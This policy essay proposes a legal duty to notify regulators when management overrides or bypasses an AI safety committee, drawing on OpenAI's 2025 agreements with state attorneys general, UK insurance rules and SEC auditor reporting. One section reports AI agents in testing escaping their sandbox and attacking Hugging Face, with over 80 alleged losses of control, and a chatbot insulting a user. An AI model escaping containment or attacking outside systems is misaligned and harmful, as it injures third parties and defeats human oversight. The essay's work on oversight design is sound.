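# Mandatory notice to regulators when management overrides an AI safety committee

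## What an override notice is, and who can overrule AI safety committees now

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have set up internal bodies to judge whether a model is safe enough to release or to use inside the company. A safety committee is any such body, whether it only advises on the decision or must approve it. An override happens when management or the board goes ahead against the committee's finding, advice, condition or refusal. An override notice is a legally required report of an override to a public authority.

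No AI statute appears to require a company to notify regulators when management overrides its AI safety committee. The idea comes from older fields. Auditors, securities lawyers, insurers and banks all work under rules that partly resemble it. The argument for extending it to AI is that the people best placed to see a model's dangers work for the company that wants to sell it, and when they object and are overruled, outsiders tend to learn of it late or never. With a notice, regulators would learn of the disagreement while there may still be time to act. The main worry is that managers may stop consulting the committee, or the committee may soften its findings, so that there is nothing to report.

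### One release dispute and five possible rules

Suppose a developer called Northgate plans to release a model on 1 June. Its testers find that the model can help an unskilled person break into a company network, and that the filter meant to prevent this fails in one attempt in ten. The safety committee recommends waiting three weeks for a better filter. The chief executive reads the recommendation, decides that the model adds little risk beyond that of models rivals already sell, and releases it on 1 June.

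If Northgate's rules or a statute had required the committee's approval, the committee could have vetoed the release. Under an override notice requirement, the chief executive may still release the model, but Northgate must tell the authority that the chief executive overruled the committee's advice to wait.

A hold delays a release for a set period. Under a ten-day hold, Northgate could not release the model before 11 June, whatever the authority thought of the dispute. Legislators can attach a hold to an override notice to give the authority time to read the notice before the model is released. They can also require notice without a hold, and can even allow the notice to arrive after the release.

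Incident reporting starts from harm or a near miss, so Northgate has no incident to report on 1 June. It must file a report in August if a thief uses the model that month to enter a hospital's network, but it never has to file one if nobody misuses the model. The override notice is due either way, because the decision itself triggers it. Some notices will therefore concern releases that turn out to be harmless, and in some of those cases the chief executive will have been right to overrule the committee.

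Whistleblowing depends on one person's choice. A member of Northgate's committee could write to the authority on her own initiative, and the law might protect her from dismissal if she did. But usually nothing requires her to write, and she has to decide alone whether the matter is serious enough to risk her career. An override notice shifts that burden to a filer, a person or body that has a legal duty to report and commits a violation by failing to do so.

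Legislators can combine these rules. Notice is still useful where a committee has a veto, because the company may ignore the veto or take it away, and an authority that relies on it needs some way to find out. This issue already arises at OpenAI, where the senior safety committee holds something close to a veto.

### OpenAI's two layers of review

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan and obtained conditions before agreeing not to object. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, listed "safety will be prioritized" among the results of the negotiation in *Attorney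 General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

The lower layer of review is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own document for deciding when a model is safe to release, defines its role. The group assesses which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, then makes recommendations. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk, and the board's safety committee can review that decision. Overriding the group is therefore an ordinary use of management's authority, and the framework provides for no notice of it beyond the board.

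The group's standing has also become less certain. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, pointed out in September that OpenAI had published a second, narrower document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI can be penalised under California law for breaking that document's commitments. Only the older document assigns those judgments to the Safety Advisory Group. If the coalition has read the two texts correctly, management could depart from the group's advice without breaching the framework the state can enforce.

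The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, sits above the group. Its powers rest partly on the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), which OpenAI and the state agreed to on 27 October 2025.

Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC in the nonprofit rather than the PBC. It also requires the two entities to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over PBC actions relating to safety and security, consistent with practice before the reorganisation. The scope of that right depends largely on the contract and past practice, neither of which is public. As Not For Private Gain noted, OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security matter, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval. OpenAI must, however, promptly give the Attorney General the contract and any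 material amendment to it.

Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, to be a director of the nonprofit and bars him from being a director of the PBC. He may observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the information that PBC directors regularly receive, along with anything else they see on safety and security. Management would therefore find it hard to take a dispute with the SSC to the PBC's board without his knowledge. These rights help him less when managers settle a question among themselves and send the board no documents about it.

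Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require mitigation measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The same paragraph requires the nonprofit to give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

Delaware obtained similar terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the SSC stays with the nonprofit, can halt releases, and has a chair from outside the PBC's board. The state's Attorney General also receives advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

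### What California would and would not hear

OpenAI must therefore notify California before changing what the SSC is allowed to do. But the memorandum does not expressly require anyone to report that an SSC decision was overruled.

If the committee ordered a three-week halt and the PBC released the model anyway, the committee's written authority would not change. The same is true if the nonprofit's full board set the order aside for that one model, which the memorandum neither expressly permits nor expressly forbids. The notice clause in paragraph 11 therefore does not obviously apply in either case, and the state is not assured of any warning. Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' written notice to the state, but only before the nonprofit consents to any of four events: a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that weakens the nonprofit's special shares, or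 a move of either headquarters out of California.

The state has other ways to find out about an override, but they all depend on OpenAI's own view of what is worth raising. Paragraph 18 provides for quarterly meetings with senior PBC staff and twice-yearly meetings with members of a nonprofit board committee, and OpenAI has to work with the state to provide "timely information about its operations". On a reasonable reading, a release in defiance of the SSC belongs on the agenda of those meetings. It would probably also breach the contract behind the approval right, and a habit of reversing the committee might amount to a material change in its authority. A candid company would act on these readings. But the meeting clause sets no deadline and no required contents, whereas a notice under paragraph 19 must include all material facts, and one that omits required information does not count as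 filed.

Another reason the contract is a weak safeguard is that its two parties, the nonprofit and the PBC, have nearly the same directors. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment written a year after the deal, counted eleven directors on the nonprofit's board, all but two of whom also sit on the PBC's. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. If the PBC broke the contract, a board made up mostly of PBC directors would have to decide whether to enforce it.

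### How the committee has used its powers

The best evidence of the SSC at work is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, and waiting for an answer delayed the model. Kolter also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

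This testimony was sworn, but it came from a director of an organisation on trial, and it fits two accounts. The committee may have real authority that management respects, or it may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. The dates, models and reasons are not public, so it is impossible to tell which. Either way, there are no known overrides, so as far as anyone can tell, a notice duty in force over that period would have produced no filings. The phrase "sort of formally" also matters for drafting such a duty, because much of the committee's influence seems to run through questions and requests for data, and it is hard to say when a manager has overridden a question.

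Critics doubt that the SSC can learn enough to object. Its members are part-time directors, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support its oversight of the PBC, although it had hired people for grantmaking. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, reported from Kolter's testimony that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The committee may rely on them, but they report to the management whose decisions it reviews. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum obliges the PBC to supply staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires. The *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as a duty to staff the SSC properly, but the paragraph does not mention the committee.

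OpenAI does not seem to have answered the point directly. The closest thing to a reply came from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, at the same trial. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the nonprofit's oversight role. That may be too harsh, because the question was about research staff, but his answer doesn't show that the committee has staff of its own.

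### The events of 2026

Two months after Kolter testified, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the sequence that Not For Private Gain reconstructed from OpenAI's disclosures, somebody could have stopped the testing at several points. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack followed within the week.

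Whether the SSC knew of any of this beforehand is not public. On the known facts, nobody overruled a safety committee, so no override notice would have been due. The case is closer to a bypass, in which a company proceeds without putting the matter to its committee. Paragraph 11 gives halting a release as an example of the SSC's power, but these decisions concerned testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. A notice duty tied only to release would not cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began.

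In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its authorised tasks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. CBS News did not mention the SSC playing any part in the decision. The committee may have insisted, or management may have reached the same view without it. Either way the model was held back, so there was no override, but the episode shows how little outsiders can learn about who makes these decisions.

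The annual report that the memorandum requires from the PBC could supply some of this. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use it to disclose when and how the SSC had required mitigations or delayed a model. Paragraph 17 calls only for public reports that demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

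In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The claims are untested, and OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the state. The Attorney General's Office had secured regular meetings and a promise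 of timely information from OpenAI a year earlier. If the complaint is even roughly right, a general promise to keep the state informed is a poor substitute for a duty to report particular events.

OpenAI has also agreed to let more outsiders examine its models and monitoring from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, with public reports to follow. More people might therefore notice if management disregards a warning. ITPro describes access and publication, but no power for the assessors to decide whether a model is released.

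### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large developers have no comparable public agreement with a state that fixes their decision structures. Most of what is known about those structures comes from frameworks that the companies write and can change themselves. The details below are from the 2025 versions.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The officer had to tell the board about any breach of the policy that posed a material risk. Anthropic also promised to notify a US government agency if a model needed more than the company's baseline protections, but that promise depended on the model's capabilities. Anthropic would not have had to tell anyone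 outside the company about a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The company has since rewritten the policy.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an internal body such as the company's AGI Safety Council was to review and approve the response plan when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. The framework did not specify who could reverse a council's decision. Google said it aimed to share information with governments when a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but this did not cover cases where a council was overruled on a lesser risk.

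Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also of February 2025, described a simpler arrangement in which reviewers assessed the risk that remained after safeguards, and a leadership team then asked for more testing, required further mitigations or approved the release. The reviewers informed leadership's decision but issued no separate verdict for leadership to reject. A duty to report overrides would have covered very little at such a company, and a developer that wanted to avoid the duty could arrange its reviews in the same way.

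## Defining the override that must be reported

The existing rule closest to an override notice comes from British insurance. A with-profits fund pools policyholders' money and pays them bonuses that depend on the fund's performance. The insurer's owners often have an interest in the same fund, so the board has to make decisions that favour one group at the other's expense. *COBS 20.5 With-profits governance*, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook for the firms it regulates, requires the insurer to appoint a with-profits committee to advise the board on these conflicts, though an independent person or a non-executive director can fill this role for some smaller or simpler funds. The rules give the committee no veto and leave ultimate responsibility for the fund with the board.

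### What a UK insurer must report

Rule 20.5.5R, which dates from April 2013, requires the board to obtain the committee's advice when either the board or the committee thinks a significant issue for policyholders needs considering. The board must allow enough time for a fully considered answer and then give the advice due regard. If it decides to depart from the advice "in any material way", it must explain its reasons in full and give the committee a reasonable period to respond. The board must consider that response and, if it still disagrees, give any further reasons where appropriate. The insurer must notify the FCA of the board's decision if the committee considers the issue significant enough and asks the board to have the FCA informed.

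Suppose an insurer wants to charge £20 million of a computer project's cost to the fund, and the committee advises that £12 million would be fair. The board charges the full £20 million and explains why. The committee replies that shareholders will get most of the benefit, but the board keeps its figure. The insurer does not yet have to notify the FCA, but it must do so if the committee then asks it to.

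The insurer therefore files the notice, but only the committee can require it. This stops a board from avoiding a report by deciding that the dispute was minor. The committee can also let small disagreements go, so the FCA does not receive a notice about every one.

The drawback is that somebody on the committee has to ask for the notice. That could be awkward at Phoenix Life, where the *Terms of Reference of the With-Profits Committee* (2024) require the insurer's board to approve the appointment, reappointment and removal of the committee's members. A member who wants a notice must ask the people who decide whether she keeps her seat to report their own decision to the regulator. FCA guidance also expects a committee to ask only "in exceptional circumstances", so a low number of notices would not show that boards usually follow the advice they get. The chapter does not require the FCA to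 publish or count the notices.

The rule sets no deadline for the notice and does not expressly stop the board from acting before the FCA has read it. Its strongest feature may be the full records the FCA expects insurers to keep of the committee's requests, the material it produces, and the board's decisions and reasons for departing from advice. A supervisor can later use these records to reconstruct a dispute, even if the committee never asked for a notice.

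### What late reporting gives up

The current US rule on special counsels, the Department of Justice's *Office of Special Counsel* (July 1999), makes the report automatic but allows it to come much later. A special counsel is a prosecutor whom the Attorney General appoints to run a particular investigation with some independence from the Justice Department.

The Attorney General does not supervise the special counsel day to day, but may ask for an explanation of any step in the investigation. Under § 600.7 of the US federal regulations (eCFR), the Attorney General must give "great weight" to the special counsel's views, but may block a step that is "so inappropriate or unwarranted under established Departmental practices" that the special counsel should not pursue it. An Attorney General who blocks a step must tell Congress.

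eCFR's *§ 600.9 Notification and reports by the Attorney General* sets the timing. When the investigation ends, the Attorney General must describe and explain any blocked steps to the chairman and senior minority member of each house's judiciary committee, as far as the law allows. The special counsel does not have to request this, and the Attorney General cannot leave out a blocked step because it seems unimportant.

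When Robert Mueller finished his investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, Attorney General William Barr wrote to the committees on 22 March 2019 that there had been no such instances. Such a statement has some value because it commits the Attorney General in writing to a claim that the special counsel could contradict if Congress questioned him. It reveals less about informal pressure, because the Attorney General has not formally blocked anything if a special counsel drops an idea after a discouraging conversation.

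If an Attorney General blocks a search in the second month of a two-year investigation, Congress may not hear of it for another 22 months. By then the evidence may be gone, and Congress can do little more than criticise the decision. One plausible reason for the delay is that an early report might reveal the direction of the investigation to its targets. But the drafters did not think every report could wait, since the same regulation requires the Attorney General to notify Congress upon removing a special counsel.

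The equivalent for AI would be an annual list of overrides. If Northgate, the developer in the earlier example, released its model on 1 June against its committee's advice, the authority might read about it the following January. The authority could still learn from the list that, for example, the same executive had overruled the committee five times. But it would have lost the chance to question the release beforehand, and if Northgate had published the model's weights (the files needed to run it), nobody could take them back. The secrecy argument is also weaker here, because the authority could keep a notice confidential without tipping off a suspect. An annual statement that there were no overrides would be a useful addition to prompt notices but a poor replacement for them.

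### Departing from advice and breaking a veto

Both rules cover decisions that the decision-maker was entitled to make. The insurer's board may reject its committee's advice, and the Attorney General may block a special counsel's proposal. An AI statute also has to cover a company that ignores a binding veto.

The committee at Phoenix Life usually advises, but court schemes from past transfers of insurance business give it binding powers over certain funds. It is responsible for investment and bonus policy in one fund, and the company needs its approval to enter or change reinsurance contracts in another. However, the clause on telling the regulator covers only a board decision to depart from the committee's "advice or recommendation". If the board changed a reinsurance contract without the required approval, it would break the scheme, yet on a literal reading the committee could not use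 that clause to request a notice. Other duties might well oblige the insurer to report the breach, but an AI developer might have no such duties.

A statute that copied the insurance wording could cover management rejecting a committee's advice but miss the more serious event of management overriding a committee's veto. The same gap could arise at OpenAI, whose Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. A statute limited to overridden vetoes would never apply to a company whose committee only gives advice. The definition needs to cover both events, and the notice should state which one the company is reporting.

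The authority should treat the two kinds of notice differently. A company that departs from advice has done nothing unlawful, and if the authority treats its notice as an admission of fault, managers will have one more reason to keep questions away from the committee. A company that overrides a veto is reporting its own violation, so its lawyers will look for a way to argue that the veto did not apply. The duty to notify should therefore apply whenever the committee has said in writing that its approval was needed, even if the company disagrees.

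### Seven cases for a definition

People can disagree about whether a general definition of an override covers a particular event. The table compares seven possible events at Northgate with the FCA's wording and gives suggested wording that would cover each one. "Board" means the insurer's governing body.

| Event at Northgate | Would the FCA wording catch it? | Wording that would |
|---|---|---|
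| The committee advises against a release and the chief executive goes ahead | Only if the board makes the decision and the committee asks for a notice | The company releases or uses a model after the committee has advised against it or refused approval |
| The committee agrees to a release on condition that a filter stays on, and a manager later turns it off | Only if the board decides to drop the filter and the committee asks | A condition lasts until the committee lifts it in writing, and knowingly ending or weakening it is an override |
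| The company never consults the committee | No | The company begins a release or use that needs review before the committee has answered |
| The company calls a new model a minor update and skips the review | No, unless the committee finds out and insists on advising | The committee decides which changes need review, and the company sends it a list of every change treated as exempt |
| The board, and not management, overrules the committee | Yes, if the committee asks | The decision counts whoever in the company makes it |
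| The committee says no, then says yes under pressure | No | A recorded objection stands until the committee records what changed its answer |
| The committee's deadline passes without an answer | No | Silence counts as an objection |

The first and fifth cases depend on who makes the decision. The FCA's wording covers only the governing body, which makes sense for an insurer because the handbook gives that body ultimate responsibility for the fund. At an AI developer, the chief executive may decide alone, and the board may hear about it later or not at all. A statute that copied the FCA's wording would miss this simplest kind of override. If the statute referred only to management, a chief executive could avoid the notice by taking a disputed release to a friendly board and letting the directors overrule the committee. Naming both the governing body and management would cover both kinds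 of override.

Conditions are harder because the override may come long after the committee has finished its work. Suppose Northgate's committee clears the model on 1 June provided the filter stays on. On 20 July a product manager turns the filter off for business customers, who have complained that it blocks legitimate security work. She may never have heard of the condition. No one has deliberately overruled the committee, but the model is now in use on terms the committee rejected.

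The word "knowingly" in the table separates this kind of override from an ordinary fault. A crash in Northgate's filter is an incident. It becomes an override if engineers find the crash and managers decide to keep the model running without the filter. To stop companies from claiming they did not know about a condition, the statute could require a register of all conditions in force and treat the company as knowing its contents. The product manager's decision would then count as an override even if she had not read the register.

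If the committee misses its deadline, the board has received no advice, so there is no departure to notify. This would be true even if the board had allowed only a single afternoon for a complex question, which would probably break the FCA's requirement to give the committee sufficient time. Treating the committee's silence as an objection solves this problem. The rule would be risky if the committee had a veto, because its members could stop a product by doing nothing. Under a notice duty, the company can still go ahead, and the worst outcome is an unnecessary notice.

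The company should also not be able to use up the committee's review time by withholding information. Phoenix Life normally has to send out its committee's papers at least five working days before a meeting. An AI statute could set a similar minimum and start counting only once the committee has the data it asked for. That would matter at OpenAI, whose committee chair testified that requests for more data had often delayed models. Releasing a model while such a request was outstanding would then count as an override, without any need to decide whether the request amounted to an objection.

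Reversals are the hardest of the seven to write a rule for, because a committee ought to change its mind when the evidence changes. Northgate's testers might repair the filter and find that it now fails once in 500 attempts instead of once in ten. Or the chief executive might tell the committee's chair that a delay would make the next funding round fail. In both cases the last document in the file would be an approval. Under the wording in the table, the committee would have to record what changed its answer, and if it recorded nothing, the company would have to notify the regulator. Members under pressure can usually find something to write, so the rule would catch only careless committees. But the first answer would stay on file, and an inspector could compare it with the second. The rule would not catch objections that members never wrote down because they expected to lose. The later discussion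 of whether notice deters overrides takes up that problem.

The definition also needs a threshold, because regulators don't want a notice every time a company ignores minor advice, such as a comment on the wording of a help page. The FCA lets the committee decide which overrides to report, while US law gives auditors a three-part test, which the next section covers. For AI, it seems reasonable to make the notice automatic when management overrides the committee's objection to the release or use of a model, or a condition the committee has set on either, and to require notice about other advice only when the committee requests it. Members would then not have to ask for a notice in the cases where asking would be most uncomfortable.

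### A reported bypass in India

The best-documented example of a bypass involves the joint Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, created to review new models. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, the companies established the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment", and they used the process for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

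Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public in India before the safety board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in a 2024 article that the NZ Herald also carried. He said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased model. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. In his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

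Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but later reporting supports the main point. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that Microsoft had run the test without the joint board's approval. One of OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

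Microsoft's statements have changed. In early 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". When Kokotajlo's account appeared, another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed it and said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The New Yorker published its own investigation in April 2026, and Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If that report is accurate, Shaw's denial was wrong on the central point.

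The public had some evidence at the time. On 23 November 2022, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed to the magazine that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. A regulator who read the post would have learned that a chatbot had been rude to a user, but not that a safety board existed or that Microsoft had not waited for it.

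The FCA's wording would not have required a notice here. The safety board had given no advice about the test, so Microsoft had none to depart from. Once the board found out, it could in principle have advised Microsoft to stop and asked for a notice if Microsoft refused, but according to Kokotajlo it didn't try. A bypass therefore has to trigger the notice whether or not the committee complains.

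An earlier version of the insurance rules dealt with consultation more directly. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, requirements that the FCA's predecessor settled on after a 2011 consultation made insurers promise, in the committee's terms of reference, that the board would consult the committee in good time on every matter where the committee could reasonably expect it. An AI statute could adopt that duty and make going ahead without consulting the committee reportable in itself.

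Even then, Microsoft might have argued that a limited test was neither a first release nor a downstream deployment. And if both the 2023 statement and the later confirmation are true, the chatbot had already been running in India for about two years when Microsoft put GPT-4 into it. A duty that applied to product launches could have missed this change because only the model was new, so the definition should apply whenever a company first exposes a model to people outside its own staff, including in a test.

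It is also unclear whether this was purely a bypass. Madhyamam, citing the New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, so Microsoft may have rejected its partner's advice as well as avoiding the joint board. The definition in the table would still treat the case as a bypass, because advice from OpenAI's staff would not count as a committee finding.

### Disputed exemptions and false approvals

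The same safety board was at the centre of a dispute about whether a model needed review at all. According to Windows Central's summary of the Journal's investigation, Altman said OpenAI's legal team had decided that GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4 announced in November 2023, did not have to go through the joint board. The company's lead lawyer denied this. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, gave a similar account under oath in May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati testified Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board, and that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth.

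Her testimony, as reported, does not establish that OpenAI skipped the review. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Steven Molo, who represented Musk in the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. An expert witness discussed this claim only on the assumption that Molo would prove it.

An exemption can be defensible, because developers change their models all the time and no committee could review every change. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi, who was otherwise harshly critical of Altman, thought the decision not to send GPT-4 Turbo to the board was "not crazy" but objected to the alleged lie about the lawyers. The problem arises when the person who wants to release the model also decides whether the change is small. An insurer's with-profits committee has some protection against this, because it decides which specific matters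 to consider and can insist that the board hear its advice on a significant issue. But it must first know the issue exists, so the wording in the table requires the company to send its committee a list of exempted changes. Such a list would have brought the GPT-4 Turbo question to the safety board without anyone having to rely on Altman's account of what the lawyers thought.

Directors can also be misinformed about approvals. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Journal's Keach Hagey, recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned it had approved only one. A statute could guard against this by accepting only the committee's own written record as proof of an approval. Under that rule, OpenAI would have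 owed a notice if it had then released either of the other two enhancements, whatever the directors believed at the time.

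## Setting who reports and by when: auditors and illegal acts under Section 10A

A company that has overruled its own safety committee has little reason to report the override promptly, even if a statute requires it. US securities law deals with a similar problem in company accounts. When a public company's auditor concludes that the company has left a serious illegal act uncorrected, the company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the company misses that deadline, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. The auditor has a separate legal duty to report, and the SEC can fine it for failing to do so.

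The duty comes from Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act (U.S. Code § 78j–1). Congress added it in December 1995, after several earlier bills with the same basic provisions. A House report on a 1992 bill, which the SEC (1996) quoted when proposing rules under the new section, described the aim as "earlier warning" to the SEC of certain illegal acts. Under the older rules, the SEC might have had to wait for a critical audit report or a public filing about a change of auditor.

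### From suspicion to a report to the board

An auditor that becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred" must decide whether a breach is likely to have happened and, if so, what it could cost the company, including fines and damages. This duty applies even if the act seems too small to affect the accounts. An illegal act is any breach of a law or binding regulation, so bribery and illegal dumping count as well as false accounting.

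Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must then inform management as soon as practicable. The auditor must also make sure that the audit committee, the independent directors who oversee the audit, is adequately informed about the act. If the company has no audit committee, the whole board must be informed instead.

If the company investigates and fixes the problem, the process ends there. The auditor has to go further only if it reaches three conclusions:

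1. The illegal act has a material effect on the company's financial statements.
2. Senior management has not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and the board has not made it do so.
3. The auditor reasonably expects this failure to justify departing from its standard audit report, or resigning.

An auditor issues a standard report to tell investors that the accounts are fair, and departs from it to warn them of a problem. An act can be material because of its nature or its size. Once the auditor has reached all three conclusions, it must report them directly to the board as soon as practicable. Up to this point, nothing has gone to the SEC and no step has a fixed deadline.

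### The two one-day deadlines

Suppose an auditor learns in April 2026 that a manufacturer may have bribed an official to win a contract. The auditor tells the finance director and the audit committee, who promise to look into it but have done nothing by late May. The contract is large enough to matter to the accounts, and the auditor expects to warn investors in its audit report. The auditor sends its conclusions to the board on Monday 1 June.

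The company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday 2 June and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor has not received a copy by then, it must send the SEC its own report by the end of Wednesday 3 June. Only business days count, so if the board had received the report on Friday 5 June, the deadlines would have been Monday 8 June and Tuesday 9 June.

Some commenters asked for five business days at each stage, which would have made the auditor's report in the example due nearly two weeks later, on Monday 15 June. When the SEC adopted its rules in 1997, it treated such requests as outside the scope of its rulemaking, and in some cases as contrary to the statute.

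One day is enough because the company has very little to decide. It does not have to admit that anyone paid a bribe, or even form a view on whether anyone did. The deadline starts when the board receives a report, a date the board cannot easily dispute.

But the SEC still hears of the bribe about two months after the auditor did. The one-day deadlines prevent delay only after the auditor has made up its mind. A hesitant auditor can spend much longer on the earlier steps, and people can disagree about how much time "as soon as practicable" allows.

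### Resigning does not end the duty

An auditor cannot avoid reporting to the SEC by resigning, though people often summarise its duty as "resign or report". The third paragraph of Section 10A(b) gives the auditor that choice when it doesn't receive a copy of the company's notice. The fourth paragraph requires an auditor that resigns to send the SEC its report anyway, within one business day of the company's failure to notify. In the example, an auditor that resigned on Wednesday 3 June would still have to send the SEC its report that day.

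An auditor that resigns must still furnish a copy of its report, as the SEC's 1997 release correctly states. Even the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) leaves this out, and describes the auditor as having to resign or furnish the copy.

An auditor can still avoid the duty by resigning earlier. The fourth paragraph applies only to an audit firm that has reported to the board and has not received a copy of the company's notice. If the auditor in the example had resigned in April, when it first heard about the bribe, it would have had no board report to send.

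The SEC has other ways to notice such a departure. A public company must disclose a change of auditor, including any recent disagreement with the departing firm and whether that firm had stopped trusting management's statements. According to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, SEC staff read these disclosures for signs that somebody should have filed a Section 10A report. The SEC received about 2,800 such disclosures in fiscal year 2002. An AI authority could use the same check by requiring developers to report when a member leaves the safety committee and whether that member had an unresolved objection.

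### What the notice contains and who reads it

Under Rule 10A-1 (reproduced by FindLaw), the company's notice must be in writing, identify the company and the auditor, and give the date the company received the auditor's report. The company must also attach the report or a summary that describes the suspected act and its possible effect on the accounts. It may add its own views, so a board that thinks the auditor is mistaken can tell the SEC why from the start.

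A company that writes its own summary may play down what the auditor found. The auditor receives a copy of the notice, but Section 10A does not require the auditor to correct a misleading one. An older rule for brokerage firms was stricter. As the SEC described it in 1997, a broker's auditor had to write to the regulators if the firm's notice did not arrive within 24 hours or if the auditor disagreed with its contents. An AI statute could copy the brokerage rule, but it would be simpler to make the company attach the committee's full finding.

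The SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant must receive the notice by the deadline. GAO found that the office logged each report and forwarded it to the Division of Enforcement, which investigates violations, and to other divisions, including the one that reviews companies' financial filings. The SEC may also pass a notice to other authorities.

The SEC does not make these notices public. It treats them as investigative records, which are exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. It argued that early publication could interfere with an investigation, prejudice a trial or expose a confidential source. The company must still make any public disclosures that other rules require. The SEC thinks investors benefit indirectly, because a company is unlikely to publish an account that conflicts with what it has told the regulator privately.

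The SEC also expects the duty to give auditors "additional leverage" over management. In the example, the auditor could warn the finance director in May that the SEC would soon hear about the bribe unless the company acted. This effect seems plausible, but the SEC predicted it in 1997 and repeated the prediction in 2025 without citing evidence that it had come true.

### Protection for reporting and penalties for silence

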